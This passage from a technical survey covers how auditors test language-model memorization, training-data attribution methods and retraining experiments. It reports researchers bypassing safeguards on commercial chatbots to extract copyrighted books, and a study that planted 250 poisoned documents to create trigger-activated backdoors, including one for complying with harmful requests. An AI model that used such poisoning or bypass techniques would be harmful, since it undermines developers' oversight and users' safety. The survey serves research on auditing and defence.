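An audit can also underestimate memorization if a supposed control was in the training data. Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained text from before the cutoff, and ten of these had some of the highest scores. Removing all twelve raised the estimated share of memorized 50-token suffixes from 0.44 to 3.06 percent at the strictest possible setting, where a passage has to score higher than every control. Among the books, *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen. One well-known quotation could have raised the threshold for the whole book to nearly 1.

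The researchers searched the web for the sources of such passages, and a person checked each one before removing it. In a lawsuit, the side trying to prove memorization would benefit from excluding high-scoring controls, so the other side should be able to inspect the list of exclusions.

Sometimes no good control exists. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare with the old ones, so an auditor would have to use other mysteries or general English prose and make a weaker claim. The hiking magazine publishes similar articles every month, so it could use those that appeared after the training cutoff, once it had removed any passages copied from older issues.

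### The argument that extraction is unreliable

Two papers from 2025 seem to challenge extraction as evidence. In one, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues report the removal-and-retraining experiment. They mainly challenge the n-gram definition of membership, and they also found a high overlap between the texts that a model completes and those it trained on. Cooper and colleagues therefore go too far when they cite the paper as an example of the view that extraction is unreliable.

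Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, make a more general objection. They argue that producing a text does not prove memorization, because people can induce a model to output almost anything and because some outputs are the result of generalization. A model can give the correct answer to an addition problem that it has never seen. They propose measuring memorization by how much the model helps to compress a text, beyond what a good general model could achieve. If q(x) is the tested model's probability for the text and r(x) is the general model's, the number of memorized bits is

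log₂ max{q(x), r(x)} − log₂ r(x).

If the general model gives a passage of the hiking article a probability of one in 10¹⁵ and the tested model gives it one in 10⁴, the tested model has memorized about 37 bits of it. If the general model predicts the passage at least as well as the tested model, the measured memorization is zero. This method compares two models on one text, whereas the matched comparison tests one model on different texts.

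Morris and colleagues first trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so anything the models retained had to be memorization. The amount memorized stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data they added. Their largest model in this experiment had about 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to commercial models is speculative. If it held for a model with 8 billion parameters, the limit would be about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. Even if the text were compressed, such a model could store only a small fraction of it.

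Morris and colleagues trained models on web text in sequences of 64 tokens. When the training set was very small, the models could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the set grew, the completion rate fell until it almost equaled the rate for unseen test sequences. They concluded that, with enough data and no duplicates, generalization accounted for all the successful extractions.

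Cooper and colleagues object that the test sequences may have had near-duplicates in the training data, in which case completing them would also have been memorization. Morris and colleagues report "perfect deduplication", but the extra step they describe dealt with sequences that became identical when cut to 64 tokens, which would leave slightly different copies in place. Without a search for such copies, it is hard to tell how many of the completed test sequences were unfamiliar to the models.

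The experiment still supports matched comparisons, because it tests training text and unseen text with the same procedure. When the two rates are equal, Cooper and colleagues would also not claim memorization. The result applies to average text in a deduplicated collection, tested by greedy decoding. It does not rule out memorization of a bestseller that appears all over the web, or of text whose probability is unusually high but too low for greedy decoding to produce.

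Cooper and colleagues answer another common objection, that a model picking words at random will eventually produce any text, by pointing to the number of attempts required. If a model needs a thousand attempts to produce a passage from an old novel and 10²¹ to produce the most predictable passage in a new one by the same author, luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

### Extraction from commercial models

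Most commercial services do not reveal the probabilities that these calculations require, so an auditor has to rely on what the models write. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to obtain entire books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only long runs of text that matched the book almost word for word. In their most successful runs with *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they obtained these shares of the book:

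| Model | Share of the book obtained |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers had to bypass safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not on the other two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of three other books, two of which are in the public domain. The team tried eleven books still under copyright and chose most of them because an open-weight model had memorized much of their text. But most experiments yielded no more than 10 percent of a book.

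Ahmed and colleagues do not present the figures as a ranking, because they used different settings for each model. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0 percent may reflect its safeguards more than how much it had memorized. The experiments show that a widely used chatbot could reproduce almost an entire novel. Even without a calculated threshold, a match of that length is too long for predictability to explain. All four models are now old, and the experiments do not show what current ones would produce.

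Researchers usually require a match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, and much shorter matches are harder to interpret. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuning lets users extract large parts of copyrighted books, but its main measure counts every matching run of five or more words. The prompts were detailed plot summaries, which could themselves supply names and phrases from the book. The paper removed five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but Cooper and colleagues point out that a model could still assemble a match from separate words in the summary.

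Cooper published a critique after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the paper in copyright cases. Cooper argues that the reported results do not support the paper's claims, because the paper has no controls to show how many matches are false positives. This leaves open whether the fine-tuned models had memorized the books. Running the same procedure on books published after the models' training cutoff would estimate how many five-word matches occur without memorization.

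## Estimating which data shaped a behavior

Ideally, an auditor would test whether the hiking article changed the model's advice by retraining the model without the twelve reprints. An auditor who doesn't know which pages mattered would have to do this for every page in the corpus. Training data attribution methods try to estimate the results of such retraining with less computation, by scoring each training item for its effect on a chosen output.

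### Retraining on random subsets

Removing items one at a time is inefficient because each new model provides information about only one item. Training is also partly random, so the auditor needs many runs per item. Estimating one item's effect on a probability to within a standard deviation of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 runs, so a dataset of 50,000 images would need about 5 million runs.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoid this by training each model on a random 70 percent of the data. Every model then provides evidence about every item, because it trained either with the item or without it. For each item, they compare the two groups of models using the subtraction that defines counterfactual memorization.

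An item's memorization score is the difference in performance on that item between models trained with it and models trained without it. Its influence on another item is the same difference measured on that other item. One set of models provides both measures for all items and pairs, and the number of models needed for a given precision does not grow with the size of the dataset.

Suppose researchers train 400 small models, each on a random quarter of a corpus that contains the hiking article. About 100 of the models will have trained on the article. If those models predict 60 percent of its tokens correctly and the rest predict 35 percent, the article's memorization score is 0.25. If the models trained on the article recommend five minutes in 31 percent of their answers and the rest do so in 30 percent, the article's influence on that advice is one percentage point.

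Zhang and colleagues, who brought counterfactual memorization to language models, used this design with three text collections of about two million documents each. They found that most held-out texts received almost no influence from any single training document. The exceptions were mainly near copies of a training document. Training on a Reuters report about Israeli archaeologists raised accuracy on an identical held-out copy by 38 percentage points. Training on one website's report of a turkey recall raised accuracy on another website's report of the same recall by 3.6 points. When the influence was below about 2 points, the researchers could see no relationship between the two documents.

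Rankings from separate groups of models began to agree closely at around 96 models per group.

Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 cases in ImageNet, a large photo collection, where a memorized training image clearly improved accuracy on a test image of the same class. Most of these test images depended on only one such training image. They also tried training a full network once and retraining only its last layer on each subset. This shortcut failed completely at detecting memorized images, so a version of retraining that uses less computation can give quite different answers.

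Even the full method measures something slightly different from what the auditor wants to know. It uses models trained on 70 percent of the data, or on a quarter of it, and an item may matter more when there is less other data to learn from.

Near-duplicates make a single item's score hard to interpret. Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 copies of a model with 1.3 billion parameters on random halves of 1,500 question-and-answer records. A third of the records belonged to groups of five with almost identical answers. The researchers then calculated the influence of every record on every other:

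| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the record on itself (reduction in loss) | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the training answer (0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-duplicates had about a third as much influence on themselves, but the models reproduced them much more closely. The rest of the influence was spread over the near-duplicates, each of which helped the model predict the others. Meeus and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the distribution of influence over all training items. For the hiking article, a dozen small, similar scores would suggest that the reprints mattered together.

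### Influence functions

Training hundreds of copies of a large commercial model is impractical, but influence functions need only one trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning. The method estimates the effect of giving a training item very slightly less weight, then extrapolates to the effect of removing it completely.

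Let θ be the model's weights, L(z, θ) its loss on a training item z, and f the behavior of interest. If there are n training items, then

change in f from removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. Training on z pushes the weights in the opposite direction, so removing z shifts them toward the gradient. The curvature matrix H describes how sharply the loss over all the training data curves in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the shift larger where the curvature is small. The gradient ∇f(θ) converts the shift in the weights into a change in behavior.

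A model with one weight, θ, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 illustrates the calculation. The model predicts θ for every number z, with a loss of ½(z − θ)², so the best value of θ is the mean, 4. The curvature of the loss is 1, and its gradient on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The behavior of interest is θ itself, so its gradient is 1. The estimated effect of removing 10 is therefore ¼ × (−6) = −1.5. The true effect is −2, because the mean of the remaining numbers is 2.

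| Number removed | New mean | True change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | +1.00 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 4.67 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 4.33 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 10 | 2.00 | −2.00 | −1.50 |

Every estimate is three quarters of the true change because the formula keeps the curvature fixed, but removing one of four items reduces it by a quarter. The estimates still rank the numbers correctly. With a million items, the error from removing one would be negligible, but removing a quarter of the data at once would bring the error back.

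Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of actually retraining a simple classifier of handwritten digits. In theory, the formula requires a loss with a single lowest point and a model trained until it reaches that point, but language models meet neither condition.

### Approximations for large models

The curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a billion weights would need 10¹⁸ entries. The simplest solution, gradient similarity, omits the matrix and compares the gradient of the training item with the gradient of the output. Most other methods replace the matrix with something smaller.

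EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately. It approximates the layer's curvature by combining two much smaller matrices, one calculated from the signals entering the layer and one from the gradients at its output. Another pass over the data corrects how much curvature the approximation assigns to each main direction. K-FAC is the same method without this correction.

TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which compresses it to far fewer numbers while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients. It then estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients.

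TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, adds several corrections to this approach:

1. Divide each entry of the gradient by its typical size during training.
2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers.
3. Reduce the directions that all questions in the task share, such as those that reflect the wording of a template.
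4. Scale every gradient to the same length, so that passages with unusually large gradients do not dominate.

The score is the dot product of the processed gradients of the training passage and the output. The auditor can store the processed gradients and reuse them for new questions. The gradients for a corpus of 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes.

Unrolling follows the original training run instead of relying on the finished model alone. If the developer had left an item out of one training step, the weights after that step would have been slightly different. Later steps shrink, enlarge or redirect the difference. For plain gradient descent, a small difference δ changes at step t approximately as

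δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηₜHₜ) δₜ,

where I is the identity matrix, ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and Hₜ is the curvature at that step. Repeating this until the end of training gives the estimated difference in the final weights. Multiplying that by the gradient of the behavior gives the item's score. This avoids the assumption that training reached a lowest point, but it requires a record of the run, including the order of the data. The MAGIC method of Ilyas and Engstrom belongs to this family.

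All of these methods require the model's weights and the candidate training data, so the hiking magazine could not use them on a commercial model without the developer's help.

### Checking scores against retrained models

The linear datamodeling score is a common check on attribution scores. The auditor trains models on many random subsets of the data and measures each model's behavior. The auditor also predicts that behavior by adding up the attribution scores of the items in the model's subset. The datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements. It is 1 if they put the models in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

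A more direct check is to delete the highest-scoring items, retrain, and see whether the behavior changes more than it does after deleting random items. Both checks take too much compute for large models, so Chang and colleagues use one that takes less, which they call tail-patching. They train the finished model for one more step on a passage and measure how much the probability of the answer changes.

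Tail-patching measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, which may differ greatly from the effect of leaving it out altogether. A page from which the model learned a fact early in training may have no effect when added again at the end if the model already predicts the fact well. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that removing a document, changing how much it counts and replacing part of the data mixture are separate questions. An estimate that answers one of them does not justify a conclusion about another.

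### Texts that state an answer and texts that change it

Someone who asks where a model learned a fact probably expects a document that states it. Chang and colleagues tested whether TrackStar finds such documents. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text and chose 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight.

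| Texts searched and method | Facts with a supporting text in the top 10 | Average rise in the answer's probability after tail-patching |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences, BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41 points |
| Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90 points |
| Full training corpus, BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Full training corpus, TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding texts that state the answer, but TrackStar was better at finding texts that changed the model's answer. Wikipedia sentences already labeled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52 points on average, less than the texts TrackStar found did.

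Many of the passages TrackStar retrieved made the answer easier to guess. When the model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top-ranked passage was about a political scientist in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The name may have made an Ethiopian answer more likely. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said the writer was born in Amsterdam. Other results were noise, such as a gaming podcast for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

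Anyone can check whether a text states the answer by reading it. The claim that the text changed a model's answer is about the difference between two models, one trained with the text and one trained without it. A page can state a fact without changing the answer, and a page that never mentions the fact can still change it.

Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's results included more texts that state the fact as models grew and trained on more data. The two kinds of evidence may therefore overlap more in current models, though the gap remained large in the biggest model they tested.

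TrackStar's advantage in tail-patching is less conclusive than it looks because the test closely resembles what the method calculates. TrackStar's score compares gradients at the end of training, and tail-patching measures the effect of one more training step, which a gradient also determines.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result from a similar test. They trained a small model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and traced 25 sentences it had written. One step of training on BM25's top ten passages changed a sentence's probability by an average of 57 percent of its original value. The figure for TrackStar was 8.9 percent, about the same as the 8.8 percent for random passages. However, Berdoz and colleagues left out TrackStar's task-specific correction and counted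 increases and decreases alike. The small model's sentences also probably shared a lot of wording with its training data.

Their own method reverses the usual calculation. They train one copy of the model slightly toward the sentence and another slightly away from it, then look for the training passages whose loss differs most between the copies. The top ten passages changed the probability by 77.7 percent. In a separate experiment on literary texts, they retrained the model without the top passages chosen by each method. The loss on the generated sentences rose more without this method's passages than without those chosen by BM25 or TrackStar. Retraining gives better evidence than tail-patching, but this experiment covers only four sentences.

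### Shared procedures behind reasoning

For many behaviors, no single document states the answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to compare factual questions with simple mathematics problems. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Ranking all the pretraining data for even one question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining itself, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents for 80 questions.

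The 500 highest-ranked documents contained the answer to 55 percent of factual questions for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematics problem, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. A document that scored high for one mathematics problem tended to score high for others that required the same procedure with different numbers. For most questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included several with code or formulas for calculating a slope. Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers.

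Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn general procedures from many documents instead of looking up stored solutions. This fits the evidence well, but problems of the same type tend to share wording and format, which could explain part of the correlation. They checked the scores by deleting high-ranking documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retraining, and accuracy fell significantly more than after random deletions. They could not repeat this check for pretraining.

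### Removing a property and looking for it

A document can score high because it shares some incidental feature with the output. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, designed an experiment to find out how often influence scores identify the data that actually taught a model something. It has three steps:

1. Find every training sentence with a certain property and set these sentences aside.
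2. Train one model on all the data and another on what remains. Keep only test questions that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
3. Calculate influence scores for those questions and check whether the highest-ranked sentences have the property.

The properties were four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts. One pattern involved reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" rather than "The boy hurt herself". Another involved words such as "anymore", which can follow "I'm not playing" but not "I'm playing". The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

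Filtering mostly worked for grammar. At the two largest data sizes, it reduced accuracy to about chance or below for every pattern except the one in sentences such as "There are few cars". For words such as "anymore", accuracy at the largest size fell from 86 to 54 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

It worked much less well for facts. The researchers removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and often sentences that mentioned only one. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this reduced accuracy on questions about the 261 facts with enough support in the corpus only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent.

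Each test question had a right and a wrong version that differed only in the property. The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the right version minus their influence on the wrong one, to cancel out what the two versions had in common. They tested gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, with BM25 as a comparison.

| Property | Highest share of the top 10 with the property | BM25 compared with the best influence method |
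|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 86% | Worse |
| Restrictions on question words | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words such as "anymore" | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexives | 30% | Much better, at 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Worse |

On average, the removed data had higher influence scores than the rest. But for most properties, about half or more of the top ten sentences lacked the property in question. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity was generally the weakest.

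BM25 did poorly on facts partly because it was tested on the contrast between a correct sentence and an incorrect one. Contrasting "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves only the country names to search for, so any sentence about France scores well. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences using only the correct version, as a real auditor would normally have to do. But for reflexives and words such as "anymore", the influence methods found the relevant data only with the contrast.

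The sentences without the property were often relevant in another way. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy", even though the sentence isn't reflexive. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one part of the fact and 19 percent mentioned both. A model can use sentences that mention only France to learn that "France" is a likely answer, just as the name Alemayehu made an Ethiopian city more likely.

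A low percentage in the table therefore does not show that the scores were wrong. Retraining showed that the model needed the removed sentences as a group. The researchers did not remove the other highly ranked sentences and retrain, so they did not test whether those also mattered. The method did cause some errors. About 22 percent of the top sentences for facts were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers think these ranked highly because scaling all gradients to the same length gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

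The experiment is the most direct test so far of whether influence scores can be used to identify the data behind a pretrained model's behavior. An auditor can reasonably use the scores to decide which data to investigate, but a top-ten ranking is weak evidence that the model learned the behavior from that document.

### Why scores can mislead

Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much their results depended on chance. In their Wikipedia results, the filtered model lost 261 facts that the full model knew, but its accuracy across 3,221 facts fell by only 3.2 percentage points, or about 100 facts. It must therefore have correctly answered roughly 160 facts that the full model got wrong. The researchers suggest that removing some names eliminated wrong answers that had competed with the right ones. Random differences between the two runs could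 also have produced some of the gains and some of the losses.

Redundant documents can hide one another's effects. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested this by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. Because the facts were new, the researchers knew exactly which documents had taught the model each fact. When each fact appeared in one document, TRAK identified about 90 percent of the right documents. When each appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK identified less than 10 percent, and EK-FAC fell from 70 to 45 percent. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's result almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name.

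Part of this failure may be correct behavior, because an accurate score for removing just one of 50 such documents would be close to zero. An auditor would be wrong to conclude from near-zero scores that the documents had no effect as a group.

Adding up individual scores can badly misestimate the effect of a group of documents. Suppose the twelve reprints are the only pages that recommend five minutes. Removing any one of them might reduce the share of answers with that advice by 0.2 percentage points, which adds up to 2.4 points, while removing all twelve reduces it from 30 to 4 percent. The linear datamodeling score could easily miss this error. If an auditor trains test models on random halves of the corpus, only about one model in 4,096 will be trained without any of the reprints. A method could therefore predict the behavior of almost every test model and still be badly wrong about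 the effect of removing all twelve. Matlin and colleagues also warn that summed scores are not group effects, and describe a study in which removing the 10 percent of documents with the highest scores for toxic output reduced toxicity by no more than 10 percent.

Scores also depend on what the auditor measures. Many methods use the loss, but if p is the probability of the correct token, the gradient of the loss is

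∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log(p / (1 − p))).

The factor 1 − p almost eliminates the gradient of a token that the model predicts confidently. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient is a hundredth of what it would be if the auditor measured the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A word that states a well-learned fact may therefore contribute almost nothing to its document's score. Averaging over the whole document then combines this small contribution with the gradients of hundreds of irrelevant tokens.

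Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with 50 documents per fact and irrelevant documents mixed in, these changes raised the share of correct documents found by a basic gradient comparison from 1 to 100 percent. Across six methods, the average improvement was between 35 and 72 percentage points.

They also tested these changes on an existing collection of real facts, deleting the highest-ranked documents and retraining. After the largest deletion, accuracy fell by 8 percent with TRAK's usual score and by 40 percent with log-odds. For EK-FAC, making both changes increased the drop from 30 to 46 percent. Some disappointing results in earlier studies may therefore be due more to how researchers calculated the scores than to the data. All these experiments used fine-tuning. An auditor would also have to choose how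 many tokens to count without knowing the right number.

The auditor also has to define the behavior carefully. An auditor could score documents by their effect on the probability of one sentence about boiling water, or on the share of all answers that recommend five minutes. The first method might pick out pages with similar phrasing, while the second might pick out pages that give the same advice in different words.

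Unrolling has its own sources of error, which Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight and uses information from earlier steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared both formulas with retraining. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

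| Model | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The AdamW formula was better in every case, but its accuracy varied widely. The remaining error came mainly from assuming that each training step responds linearly to small changes. That error was larger at high learning rates and for items followed by many more training steps, so an item used early in a long pretraining run is especially hard to score. The comparison also measured the effect of leaving one item out of one step of a particular run, so even a perfect correlation would not show what would happen on average if the developer trained again.

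Researchers can now calculate attribution scores for very large models. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that ran several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors. These runs were speed tests, and each scored only 512 training sequences. Checking such scores would still require retraining models of that size.

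## Testing influence by changing the training data

Influence is a difference between models trained on different data, so the most direct way to measure it is to change the data and retrain the model. Researchers have deleted documents, rewritten them, and added new ones. The results often differ from what an auditor would expect from searching the data for relevant content or testing what the model has memorized.

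### Deleting the documents that state a fact

An auditor who wants to know how a model learned that Paris is the capital of France might search for documents that mention both Paris and France. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested how much such documents matter. They went back to early checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of two OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They altered the next batch of pretraining data and repeated that stretch of training. They tested facts that each original model had learned during that stretch.

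Replacing every document that mentioned both parts of a fact reduced accuracy, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. To keep the model from learning the fact at all, the researchers had to replace every document that mentioned either part, which meant changing 17 to 44 percent of the documents instead of 0.5 to 5 percent. Accuracy on other facts barely changed. The researchers trained on each version of the data five times, because even the same data in the same order produced slightly different models.

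In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern while controlling for the amount of text removed. They continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian text, then tested it in Persian on 500 facts, with five possible answers for each.

| Change to the Persian text | Text removed | Accuracy |
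|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 46.6% |
| Sentences with both the subject and the answer removed | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| All sentences that mention the subject removed | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Random sentences that mention neither removed | 7.79% | 47.2% |

The English model scored 26.0 percent before training on any Persian. Removing random sentences did not lower the score, so the drop to 32.4 percent must come from the missing information about the subjects. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model can connect a subject and an answer that appear in different sentences of the same document.

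A search for text that states a fact will therefore miss much of the text a model learned it from. If every sentence that recommends boiling stream water for five minutes were deleted, a model trained on the remaining text might still infer the advice. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes a more drastic approach, which replaces the names of people, places and events with placeholders throughout the pretraining data to keep a model from linking any fact to a name.

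### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting influential examples

When no keyword identifies the relevant data, an auditor can rank training examples with influence functions. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested the effect of changing the examples that such a ranking selects. For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they ranked fine-tuning examples by estimated influence on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They selected 2.5 percent of the examples from either end of the ranking, then retrained each model after deleting these examples, counting them twice (upweighting), or rewriting only their responses.

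Deletion and upweighting had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. Rewriting the responses to encourage abstention increased it, and rewriting them to discourage it had the opposite effect. The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. These are its scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where a higher score is safer and the unmodified model scored 0.841:

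| Change to 2.5% of the examples | Examples with the highest influence scores | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Counted twice | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

The new responses account for much of the effect, since even rewriting random examples to discourage refusal lowered the score by 0.21. Rewriting the examples selected by the ranking seems to have been more effective, but on another set of harmful requests the selected and random examples gave almost the same result, 0.334 and 0.346. Deleting the original examples made little difference, so an auditor can't treat the effect of rewriting an example as the effect of the original.

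Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, also had trouble changing a model's behavior by deleting training examples. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviors, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they deleted the 10 or 25 percent of examples that an attribution method ranked highest, then retrained the model. Except for refusals, this generally worked no better than deleting random examples. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting the top-ranked 10 percent did not make the model use such phrases less.

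One explanation is that the model had already learned these behaviors in earlier training, as part of acting like an assistant. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also brought out most of them. The evidence is preliminary, because Rosser and Lee used a small sample of the data and LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. They also reported that removing bold formatting from the training data did not reduce it in the model's answers. A commenter on their article tried a quick replication and found that removing bold did reduce it when applied to the right data.

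The methods worked better when the researchers knew which data caused the behavior. They mixed 6,000 harmless conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misaligned, meaning that it gives harmful or malicious answers. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to delete.

| Method of choosing | Financial examples left | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
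| No deletion | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Comparison of internal activity | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language model that read each example | 163 | 0.00% |

Deleting half of the harmful examples at random removed only about a quarter of the misbehavior. EK-FAC left fewer harmful examples than the comparison of internal activity did, but the resulting model misbehaved twice as often. It may matter which examples remain as well as how many, though the difference could be due to chance. The language model's perfect result depended on the harmful examples being easy to recognize by reading.

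### A few hundred planted documents

A very small share of a corpus can change a model's behavior. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. The trigger was meant to make the model write gibberish.

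The backdoor worked with 250 documents at every model size and did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Attack success depended on the number of documents, not their share of the data. The same was true when the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

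An auditor therefore cannot dismiss a group of documents just because it is a tiny part of the corpus. Ordinary behavioral tests would miss the backdoor, and an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have difficulty finding the documents by text search. Scoring documents one at a time could also fail, because removing one redundant document may have little effect while the others remain. Since the backdoor worked with either 250 or 500 documents, deleting a random half of the 500 would probably leave it in place.

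Writing gibberish is a simple behavior, so the experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a complicated one. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, and a commercial model's later training might do the same.

### Traits that spread through unrelated data

Data can also change a behavior without containing anything related to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered an example in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any response that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it says "cat" more often than it did before fine-tuning.

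Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and the student must start from the same weights. One hypothesis is that a model's weights link unrelated tokens, so that training it to favor certain numbers also makes it favor "cat". Those links depend on the weights, which would explain why the numbers do not affect a different model in the same way.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. In their best result for wolves with the default system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), the share of answers mentioning a wolf rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent. When they removed the system prompt that the student had seen during fine-tuning, the share was only 12.9 percent. The effect also depended on how many additional weights LoRA trained, and it disappeared when they updated all of the model's weights.

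They conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, but this seems too strong. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) also produced the effect by fully fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model, although it later faded to zero in most of those runs.

An auditor could read every list of numbers and find nothing suspicious. Testing whether the student had memorized the lists would not help either, because the auditor would learn nothing about cats from a positive result. A record of which model generated the data, and with what instructions, would be more useful than the data itself.

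### Narrow data that causes broad misbehavior

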